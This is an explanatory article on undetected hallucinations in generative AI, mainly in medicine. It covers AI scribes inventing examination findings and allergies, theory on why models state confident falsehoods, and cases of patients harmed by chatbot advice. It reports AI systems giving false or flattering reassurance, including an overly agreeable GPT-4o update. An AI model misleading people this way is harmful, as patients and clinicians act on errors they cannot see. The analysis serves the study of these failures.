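# Latent hallucinations in generative AI: undetected errors, the harm they do to people, and the limits of attempts to prevent them

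## What a latent hallucination is and how it reaches a person

Generative AI models, the software behind chatbots and automatic note-takers, sometimes produce false statements that look correct, usually called hallucinations. A hallucination is latent if nobody has noticed it by the time someone relies on the output, for instance when a doctor uses it to treat a patient or a lawyer files it with a court.

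Ambient scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note for the clinician to sign, provide a clear example. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the notes with the transcripts. Two of the three products included physical examination findings in notes of telephone consultations, where no physical examination was possible. On one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note included a physical examination section describing the rash.

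About 13 distinct errors of this sort appeared in ten consultations. A rate can't be calculated because nobody had reliably labelled which of the other consultations took place remotely. The consultations were recordings and written scenarios with no real patients, and the audit did not test whether a clinician would have caught the errors before signing. Still, such errors clearly risk misleading later readers, because doctors take examination findings to be things that a colleague saw.

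A large language model writes text by predicting the next word. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next in an enormous body of text. To write, the model computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could follow the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare the first stage of training to building an autocomplete system. Such a system should get spelling right, because spelling follows patterns, but it may invent a date to finish the sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…" if that birthday is missing from the training data. Later training reduces such errors, and many products also let the model search for documents, but a false sentence can still be as fluent as a true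 one. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong expansion. One answer named an investment fund and the stock exchange on which it supposedly trades.

An AI scribe's model writes a clinical note by continuing from a transcript. Such notes usually have an examination section, which may be why one appears even after a telephone call. This is a guess, because Fox and colleagues counted errors and did not test for causes.

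### Kinds of error

A hallucination is a plausible statement from a generative model that is false or that its source does not support. The standard terms, given in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), are factuality for correctness about the world and faithfulness for agreement with the input. Errors often violate both. If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model's summary says the regulator rejected it, the summary is both unfaithful and false. But a statement can be unfaithful even when the facts it describes are correct. The rash in the telephone note may have looked just as the note describes it, since the history came from the patient, but the call does not support the statement that a clinician examined it. Someone who checked only whether the patient had such a rash would find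 nothing wrong.

A fabrication is a hallucination that invents something, such as a court case, a quotation or an examination finding. In a chest-pain consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician asks about allergies and the patient's reply is unintelligible on the audio, but the scribe's note lists a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

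Misgrounding means citing a real source for a claim that the source does not support. A legal brief does this if it cites a real judgment for a rule that the judgment does not state. Someone has to read the judgment to find the error, because a search would only confirm that the case exists.

Omission means leaving out a fact that the source establishes and the reader needs. In another consultation from the same audit, the clinician asks about allergies and gets an answer, but the note records a new prescription and no allergy status. Strictly speaking, this is not a hallucination, since every sentence in the note could be true. It belongs with the others because it can pass review and do the same damage as a fabrication. The next prescriber may take the missing allergy status to mean that the patient has no allergies. An omission may even pass review more easily, because a reviewer has to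 remember the source or go back to it to notice what is missing, while a false sentence is visible in the note.

Researchers define "hallucination" differently. For *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the text-based papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues want a stricter rule, under which a wrong answer counts only if the model expresses no uncertainty about it. They argue that nearly all output from current models is fluent, so sounding plausible hardly distinguishes one answer from another, and that confident errors are more dangerous because they give the reader no cue to check. One can accept that confident errors are more dangerous without adopting the rule. A wrong drug dose that follows the words "I am not sure,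 but" is less likely to go unnoticed, but someone may still act on it.

### Latency depends on the check

The law of property sales has long recognized latent defects, which are faults that a reasonably thorough inspection before the sale would not reveal. A latent hallucination is similar, except that it counts as latent whenever the people and programs that handled the output did not find it, even if a careful check would have, so an absurd error in a note that nobody read is also latent.

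Whether an error is latent therefore depends on how it is checked, and the same error can be obvious to one reader and latent for another. The clinician who made the telephone call can immediately spot the invented examination if they read that part of the note and still remember the call. A colleague who opens the record six months later would not know that the consultation took place by telephone unless the note mentioned it.

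The same goes for automatic checks. In one consultation the clinician proposes a thumb splint, immediately withdraws the suggestion and chooses a wrist brace, but the note records that the thumb splint was applied. A program that searched the transcript for the name of the device would find it and pass the note. Repeating a question is also a check. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, confidently gave three different answers, none of them correct. A user who asked only once would have seen one believable title, without the conflicting answers that show at least two of the three must be wrong.

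In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI models to look for failures in 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models flagged some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. The 79% figure probably overstates how many failures went unnoticed. "Failure" here includes answers that merely missed what the user wanted. Most of the conversations also contain only one user message, so the user had no later turn in which to complain, and among longer conversations the share fell to 50%. Some users may also have noticed the mistake and left without mentioning it.

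The differences between subjects are more informative. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where, as Potts and Sudhof point out, results are easy to verify and many users are experts. One would expect this if latency depends on the reader. Potts and Sudhof also ran 2,000 of the old prompts on models that were current in early 2026, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They classed the great majority of the remaining failures as invisible, but no user saw these new answers, so this part of the study is better evidence of how often models fail than of whether anyone would notice.

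"Latent hallucination" is a descriptive label, not a settled technical term. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) uses the same words for errors in world models, which predict how a scene will change. There "latent" refers to the latent space, the internal numerical form in which the model makes its predictions. *"Tiny" Silent Hallucinations in Agentic AI* uses a related phrase, "silent hallucination", for unstated false beliefs inside an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text. Safety researchers use "latent failure" for a standing weakness in an organisation, such as a poor management decision or a flawed design. Anyone searching the literature will need several of these terms and can expect some unrelated results.

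### From the model to a person

An error that hurts someone passes through four stages: generation, checking, use and harm. Suppose the patient and the clinic in the telephone note are real. At generation, the scribe produces the sentence about the rash. Checking covers everything that happens to the note before anyone relies on it, perhaps an automatic comparison with the transcript and then the clinician's reading before signing. Use begins when someone acts on the note. Another doctor might decide that the patient doesn't need to come in, because a colleague has apparently already looked at the skin. Harm follows if the rash was a sign of something serious and treatment comes late.

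The chain can break at any of these points. The software might leave the examination section blank, or the clinician might delete it. The second doctor might ask to see the patient anyway. Or the rash might be trivial, so that the latent error does no damage. The likelihood of harm also depends heavily on the content of the error. An invented aspirin allergy in a patient with chest pain could change treatment within minutes, while a wrong start date for a mild complaint will usually change nothing.

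An error can also pass the initial checks and stay in use for weeks before anyone finds it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes 22 incidents in one AI agent system that ran continuously for a real user. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person found about 70% of them by looking at what the user was seeing, while the system's routine software tests found almost none. The paper covers only one system, and not all of the failures were hallucinations.

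Much thinking about checks in medicine goes back to the psychologist James Reason and his "Swiss cheese" model of accidents. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes a series of barriers between a hazard and the patient. Each barrier has holes that open and close at random, and the hazard gets through when the holes line up. The model is popular, but people interpret it differently. Perneger questioned 85 quality and safety professionals who said they knew it well, and their answers matched Perneger's own reading on about two-thirds of the points, where guessing would have matched on half. For hallucinations, the natural reading is that each slice is a check and each hole is a kind of error that the check misses. The randomness fits less well, because two checks can miss the same error for the same reason, which matters a good deal when estimating how many errors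 get through.

### How many errors escape

The expected number of errors that reach use is

escaped errors = N × e × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …

where N is the number of outputs, e is the share of outputs that contain an error, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the detection rates of the successive checks. A detection rate is the share of the errors present that a check catches. Each rate has to refer to the errors that the earlier checks missed. The formula counts an output with an error as one error, and it assumes that someone corrects whatever a check catches.

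As an example with invented numbers, suppose a group of clinics produces 10,000 notes and 200 of them (2%) contain a serious error. An automated check catches 40% of the 200, leaving 120. The clinicians who sign the notes catch 30% of those, or 36, so 84 notes with serious errors go into the records.

It is easy to overlook that the clinicians' detection rate must apply to the errors that the software let through. If the software catches 80 of 200 errors, and clinicians tested separately on all 200 catch half, multiplying the two miss rates gives 200 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 60 escaped errors. But some errors are easier to find than others, for both software and people. If 64 of the 100 errors that the clinicians can find are among the 80 that the software has already removed, the clinicians add only 36 catches, and 84 errors escape. In the extreme case, the second check finds only the same errors as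 the first and adds nothing. Engineers who assess chemical plants do a similar multiplication, and they count a layer of protection only if it is independent of the others. Two checks on a piece of text will rarely be fully independent, so it is safer to measure the second on what the first let through.

The formula also allows rough comparisons. Halving the error rate at generation, from 2% to 1%, would reduce the number of errors that escape from 84 to 42 if the detection rates stayed the same. For clinicians alone to achieve the same reduction, they would have to catch 65% of the remaining errors instead of 30%. With ten times as many notes and no other change, 840 errors would escape.

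The formula leaves out false alarms, which can make a check unusable. The false alarm rate is the share of error-free outputs that a check wrongly flags. In the example, 9,800 notes have no serious errors, so an automated check with a false alarm rate of 5% would wrongly flag 490 of them, in addition to the 80 notes it flags correctly. About six in seven warnings would be groundless, and clinicians might well stop reading the warnings.

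In practice, the number of undetected errors matters most and is the hardest to learn. The clinics in the example would have a record of the 116 errors that were caught, 80 by the software and 36 by the clinicians, but no record of the other 84. Their log would be the same if only 116 notes had contained errors and the checks had caught every one.

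## Predicting where a model will produce convincing falsehoods

A log of caught errors can't be used to infer the ones that were missed, so it would help to know in advance where a model is likely to go wrong. Kalai and colleagues give a partial answer for language models that have completed only pretraining, the first stage of training. They prove that the rate at which such a model generates errors depends on how badly it would do at a simpler task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Researchers already understand fairly well what makes that task hard, which gives some idea of where to expect hallucinations.

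### From sorting statements to writing them

The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts, made up of |V| valid texts and |E| errors. It assumes that training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors, which favors the model, since real training data contain many. The trained model gives each text x a probability q(x). Its error rate is the sum of q(x) over all errors, which is the chance that a text it generates is false.

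Now imagine a test. Someone tosses a coin. On heads they draw a text from the training distribution, which is always valid, and on tails they pick one of the errors at random. The task is to say which kind of text it is. Any language model can serve as a classifier here: compute q(x), answer "valid" if it is greater than 1/|E|, and answer "error" otherwise. The misclassification rate is how often this answer is wrong. The theorem is then

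error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts per error. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration, which here means how closely the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. It is calculated from all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. If those texts receive 70% of the model's total probability but make up 65% of the training text, δ is 0.05.

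In the proof, the classifier can make two kinds of mistake. One is accepting an error x, which happens when q(x), the model's probability of generating x, is above 1/|E|. Errors make up half of the test and are equally likely, so x comes up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|). Such mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

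The classifier can also reject a valid text because q(x) is too low. If 30% of the training text falls in this low-probability region, rejecting it adds 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate. A calibrated model also generates low-probability texts about 30% of the time. At most |V| of those texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the 30% must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

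A model asked for the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training data has no reason to prefer any date, so it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half the test cases, so the misclassification rate is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model guessing at random would be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

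There is good reason to expect a small δ after pretraining, which penalises the model for giving low probability to text that actually occurs. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the penalty, so a well-trained model should have little of this error left. A small δ is a weak condition, though, because a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero without having learned anything.

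### Facts that appear once

The theorem alone does not identify which statements are hard to sort. Kalai and colleagues use the term "arbitrary facts" for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In their definition, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers, and no other fact gives a clue to it. "I don't know" also counts as valid. They show that a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

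The reasoning goes back to an estimate devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a body of text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of a particular person's birthday. The next mention should be much like the others, so there is about one chance in five that it concerns someone whose birthday the text has not mentioned. A model trained on the text has no information about that person's birthday, but if it is calibrated, it will state a date about as often as the text does.

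So the facts seen once are mainly a way to estimate how much the model has never seen, and the predicted errors are about people whose birthdays it never saw. It may well memorise a birthday it saw once. The 20% is also a share of questions, not of people, with each question asked as often as it comes up in the training text.

The full bound has some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

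error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of once-seen facts, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays m is 364. If s is 20% and calibration is perfect, a million training examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while a billion guarantee about 19%. The round figure of 20% therefore assumes a very large amount of data. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about s, so the bound can't be made much stronger without further assumptions.

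Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose from near zero, roughly in line with the share of once-seen facts. They also deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, as expected if δ matters.

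Unlike the idealised setting, real training data contain errors and can state the same fact in many wordings, and users don't ask questions in the proportions found in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect these differences to raise the error rate further. However, few real facts are completely arbitrary, which tends to lower the error rate. A first name, for example, gives some hint of the decade in which a person was born.

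The bound's most important limit is that it reveals little about a finished chatbot, because later training can deliberately break the calibration on which it depends. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would give that answer far more probability than its frequency in the training data. Its δ would be close to 1, and the theorem would then allow an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues accept this, writing that a model after later training "should be poorly calibrated". They think hallucinations persist partly because the usual tests reward guessing. The bound is most useful for predicting where errors will arise if nothing is done to prevent them.

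### Rare facts, poor models and bad data

A model is likely to make up arbitrary facts that sources state once or not at all. Kalai and colleagues mention details in obituaries and the minutes of town meetings. National capitals cause few problems because they appear so often. A patient's allergies are much like a birthday, because nothing else in the conversation reliably predicts them. If the patient's reply is unintelligible, as in one of the consultations described earlier, an AI scribe has no basis for naming an allergy. Asking the model again can expose this kind of guess, as it did with the title of Kalai's dissertation.

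Other errors arise because a model represents a problem badly, even though the information is available. In a test described in the 2025 OpenAI preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models process text in chunks, here D/EEP/SEE/K, so they do not work directly with the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spells the word out and counts reliably. An older example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. No amount of extra data would fix this. To predict errors of this kind, it makes more sense to look for risky tasks than for risky topics, and to test again whenever the model changes.

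Models are well known for inventing references to publications, even though rarity should seldom be the cause. Web pages and other publications mention published work repeatedly, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may represent titles poorly, since a neural network stores them less reliably than a database does. Whatever the reason, a list of risks based on rarity alone would omit one of the best-known failures.

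A model can also copy a falsehood from its training data, so the subjects to check are those on which misconceptions are common. Later training has reduced some of these errors, including the repetition of conspiracy theories. Those that remain may be especially hard to notice, because the model will probably give the same answer each time and a reader who searches the web may find the same mistake there.

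### Confident errors despite knowledge

Models sometimes give a wrong answer with high confidence to a question they can answer correctly. To isolate such cases, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, first collected six answers to a trivia question, one by always taking the most likely next word and five with some randomness. They counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six were correct. They then asked the question again after a short preamble and kept the cases where the answer was now wrong. One preamble imitates a child asking for help with a school project. Another, with deliberate spelling mistakes, describes a weak student who only needs to pass a test.

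Finally, they measured how certain the model was of its wrong answer. They used the probability of the answer's first word or word fragment, the gap between that probability and that of the next most likely candidate, and semantic entropy. For semantic entropy, they sampled several answers and grouped them by meaning; the entropy is low if most of the answers mean the same thing. They set the threshold for certainty where it best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors the model made despite knowing the right answer counted as certain.

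The preambles are rather odd, so it is hard to say how much this failure matters in ordinary use. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) therefore added more natural prompts, such as plain requests for help and instructions to be accurate, and the failure still occurred. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when instructed to be truthful and accurate it answered "Arctic fox". Depending on the model, the questions and the prompt, the models gave wrong answers to about 4% to 14% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. In tests with the natural prompts, the models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of these errors. Multiplying the two upper figures gives about 6% of the questions the models could otherwise answer, so highly certain errors of this kind are probably much less common than errors caused by missing knowledge.

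To test whether answering correctly six times shows knowledge, Simhi and colleagues used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal state towards the pattern found in correct answers without adding new facts. On one set of trivia questions, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors where the model had never given the right answer. The difference supports their classification, although steering left most errors of both kinds in place.

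These errors are hard to predict from one model to another. Among questions that both models in a pair could answer correctly, their errors overlapped by 9% to 16%. Confident errors are more stable within a single model. When Simhi and colleagues compared their two preambles for Mistral 7B on one set of questions, the confident errors, as judged by probability, overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random samples of errors of the same size.

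Checks that look for uncertainty miss many of these cases. Simhi and colleagues tried withholding answers when repeated samples disagreed, when the model's predictions were widely spread, and when the answer had a low probability. All three methods let a substantial share of the errors through, and sampling did worst. The *HACK* study also tested prompting a model to reflect on its answer, which did even worse on confident errors. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, did best, and training them on more examples of confident errors helped a little more. But a probe needs access to that internal activity, which a hospital or law firm that buys a commercial product will rarely have.

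Both studies used small open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 2 in 9B and 27B sizes (the number is the billions of adjustable parameters). Certainty in errors was no lower in the larger Gemma than in the smaller one. Versions trained to follow instructions were more overconfident. About a fifth of Mistral's errors despite knowledge had a probability of at least 0.5, while for the instruction-trained version about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9. Neither study tested commercial chatbots, but these also go through later training, so the result is a reason to worry about them.

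More recent work has not filled the gap. In October 2026 Kim and colleagues still ran their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They reworded each question that a model had got wrong, and counted the right answer as accessible if any version produced it. The answer was accessible for 62% of these questions. For another 36%, the models never gave it and never expressed doubt. When a prompt invited the models to say "I don't know", this 36% fell to 4%, because they now expressed uncertainty at least once on most of those questions. The accessible share barely changed, at 64%. The invitation therefore seems to help mainly where the model lacks the answer.

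But one correct answer among many rewordings is far weaker evidence of knowledge than six correct answers out of six. Gemma answered the typical accessible question correctly in only 17% of rewordings, and Llama in 13%. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

The benchmark *HalluWorld* (2026) covers newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of its questions test whether a model claims certainty without grounds. These were the hardest category for most models, and GPT-5.5 got 84% of them right at its best setting. Three of the four reasoning settings did worse than no reasoning. *HalluWorld* does not separately establish what each model knows, so it does not measure how often a model is confidently wrong despite knowing the right answer. Nobody appears to have published that rate for a leading commercial model. A large buyer could run the first two steps of the test, since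 they require only the ability to ask the model questions.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the best-known argument that no language model can ever be free of hallucinations. The paper imagines a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, and it counts a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, the model gets at least one question wrong. The proof lists models, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and lists all questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up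 to that point in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid, but it defines the truth specifically so that the models get it wrong. It shows that no model would be right in every possible world, not that a model must be wrong about actual drugs or court cases. Infinitely many errors can also be rare. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but only ten of them are among the first billion whole numbers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from the infinite version that hallucination is pervasive, which does not follow. Another paper has the more careful title *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

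Xu and colleagues also give examples that do not depend on an invented truth. Listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes 2ⁿ entries, so a model whose running time grows much more slowly than that cannot finish the task for large n. No program can correctly decide every question in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, so a model that always answered such questions would sometimes be wrong. These limits have little to do with errors such as an invented allergy in a clinical note.

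OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Its preprint describes a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. The system gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that a model that never answers will never hallucinate and that their general theorem does not apply to models that receive outside knowledge. They maintain only that a model that answers some questions beyond its training data will be wrong in some possible world.

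So the two results are compatible, and part of the dispute is over what counts as a failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) considers a model asked for a grammatical sentence that it is incapable of generating, and treats a refusal as a failure to complete the task. That is reasonable when studying what models can do, but for someone trying to prevent harm, a refusal is very different from a falsehood. A scribe that wrote "reply unintelligible" would have failed to record the patient's allergies, but the next doctor would know to ask.

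The database and calculator avoid errors by answering very little, but a useful model has to answer a wide range of questions. The OpenAI preprint cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. A useful model also has to identify the questions it will get wrong, which OpenAI points out can be easier for a weaker model. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language, while one with a little has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

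Current models do not seem to judge very well which of their answers are false. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most of them answer as much as they can and make many errors, while those that make fewer errors also withhold correct answers. The paper conjectures that language models lack the ability to tell their own hallucinations from their knowledge. The comparison covers only one kind of question and the models of the time, so it can't show that models could never gain this ability. But errors that a model makes confidently despite knowing the correct answer are a particular obstacle, since a model that abstained only when it was uncertain would still make them.

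## Tracing harm to patients

Most model errors never hurt anyone. To connect one with an injury, an investigator has to establish what was wrong with the text, who relied on it, which decision changed as a result, and whether a later step could have caught the error in time. Investigators can rarely establish all of this in real cases. In medicine, the text usually reaches a patient in one of three ways: a chatbot advises the patient, a chatbot advises a clinician, or a false statement enters the medical record and later clinicians read it as something a colleague observed.

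### Advice to patients

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. A blood test seemed to show too much chloride, but his other results did not fit, and his doctors worked out with poison control that the test was probably registering bromide as chloride. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. As he recovered, he explained that he had wanted to cut chloride out of his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months.

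The injury, its cause and the decision that led to it are well documented here, but the doctors never saw the man's conversation with the chatbot. They write that he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. So the sentence he relied on may have been true, and the fault may have been in what the chatbot left out. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap, which is a stronger claim than the doctors make.

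No one else checked the AI's answer before the man applied it to his diet. Even in the emergency department, he did not at first mention taking anything, so the poisoning was discovered from his abnormal blood chemistry.

In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The complaint, as summarized in ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT advised Winters in 2025 to stay at home and limit his movement while he was having recurrent dizzy spells. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly answered that this was probably nothing dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* quotes messages from the complaint,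 including one that called the tenderness "very likely another minor piece of the long story". The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT at first told Winters to consult a professional but later stopped doing so.

If this is accurate, there were two errors, and each made the other worse. Sitting still for long periods makes clots more likely, so the advice to rest gave Winters a reason to worry about the symptom that the chatbot dismissed. FindLaw reports that, according to the complaint, one of his doctors blamed the immobility for the embolism.

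Far less is established. Winters has sued, and OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, the model he used. OpenAI also withdrew an April 2025 update that it acknowledged had made GPT-4o overly agreeable. The embolism came in July, so it is unclear whether the update affected his conversations. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that treating chatbots as the only explanation for people's medical decisions is an oversimplification.

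At least the messages that the lawyers chose to quote survive, but their link to the injury is in dispute. It depends on whether Winters would have gone to a doctor without them and whether the doctor would have found the clots. There may have been time, since Winters says in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that the symptoms lasted six weeks, though this too is the plaintiff's account.

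A chatbot can also persuade someone to go to hospital when they would otherwise have stayed at home. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes a man in his early sixties who developed chest discomfort, toothache and a cold sweat. He blamed his teeth or tiredness, and his pulse and blood pressure looked fairly normal to him. Consulting a commercial AI system about his symptoms prompted him to seek emergency care for what turned out to be a heart attack.

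Newer models seem to miss few serious cases but raise many false alarms. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, the company Cortico's own benchmark, covers 20 models and 900 cases. Cortico reports that the six best models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, missed 1.9% to 2.5% of the serious cases and treated 27% to 29% of the benign ones as more urgent than they were. If 1,000 people asked such a model about their symptoms and 50 of them had something serious, at these rates it would falsely reassure roughly one of the 50 and needlessly alarm roughly 270 of the others.

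### Medical chatbots on the public web

Many people use leading models indirectly, for example through OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers thousands of customized versions of ChatGPT. Anyone can build one and present it as a source of medical help. In *Do No Harm?* (2026), Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood searched the store in January 2026 and found 6,233 medical chatbots. They tested 1,500: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the range and 250 from the bottom. They put a diagnostic question in the style of a medical exam to each chatbot five times. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 1.

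The average score was 0.92, and 25.13% of the chatbots scored 0.8 or lower. People who reviewed a sample of 300 chatbots agreed with the automatic scoring in more than 90% of cases. The paper's abstract describes the middle and bottom popularity groups as the riskiest, but the middle group did best on this measure, with 22% scoring below 0.8, compared with 25% of the most popular chatbots and 30% of the least popular.

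The score averages consistency with the question, factual accuracy, completeness, reliable citations and justification of the reasoning, so the result does not mean that a quarter of medical chatbots give wrong answers. An answer that was perfect except for having no usable citations would score exactly 0.8. Five chatbots scored zero because they refused to give medical advice, though a wrong answer could have been more dangerous. The figure also counts every chatbot equally, however often people use it. About 86% of the chatbots in the store had fewer than 100 conversations, while 15 had more than 100,000, so a patient's chance of a bad answer depends mostly on the few that are heavily used.

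A more useful finding is that among the 1,000 most used chatbots, the accuracy score had almost no correlation with the number of conversations or reviews. Popularity is therefore a poor guide to accuracy for someone choosing a medical chatbot. Ogundoyin and colleagues infer that users rarely recognize clinical errors. That is plausible, but users were asking their own questions, not the exam question, so their reviews may not reflect how well a chatbot would answer it.

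### Advice to clinicians

When a model advises a doctor, the doctor can reject the advice, so there is at least one more chance to stop an error before it reaches the patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how such advice could affect patients. An expanded version in 2026 added more models and a randomized study of doctors.

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist with a question about a patient. Physicians picked 149 candidates from a database of 4,356 and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then reviewed each case, often adding missing information or adjusting the recommendations. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Each case has ten variants, with changes such as an extra item of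 medical history that should not affect the advice.

To grade the advice, Wu and colleagues listed sensible and harmful things a doctor might do in each case. They had eight language models propose actions, merged the duplicates and had physicians check the result, which left 4,249 actions. Three physicians independently rated each one from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or less is an error of commission. For ratings in between, neither choice counts as an error. The further a rating is from the middle of the scale, the more severe the possible harm, but an error counts as severe only if all three raters agreed that it was.

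In one of the cases, a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction. If her doctor followed Gemini's plan, the next infusion would go ahead, though the oncologist or the nurse giving the drug might still stop it because they could see and question the plan.

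Wu and colleagues focused on 20 well-known language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. An automatic grader matched each answer to the list of actions, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. A doctor who did nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* gives an outdated figure of 22%, from the study's first version.

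More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. If a plan leaves out an urgent referral, for example, the specialist who would have spotted the problem never hears of the patient. But the share is partly due to the grader, which often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions also concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without being told. The rates therefore describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice and added nothing to it.

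In the randomized part, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher for including the right actions and avoiding the wrong ones, with more weight on errors that could do more harm. Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Those who used it did better still, but this comparison is weaker because the physicians chose whether to use it.

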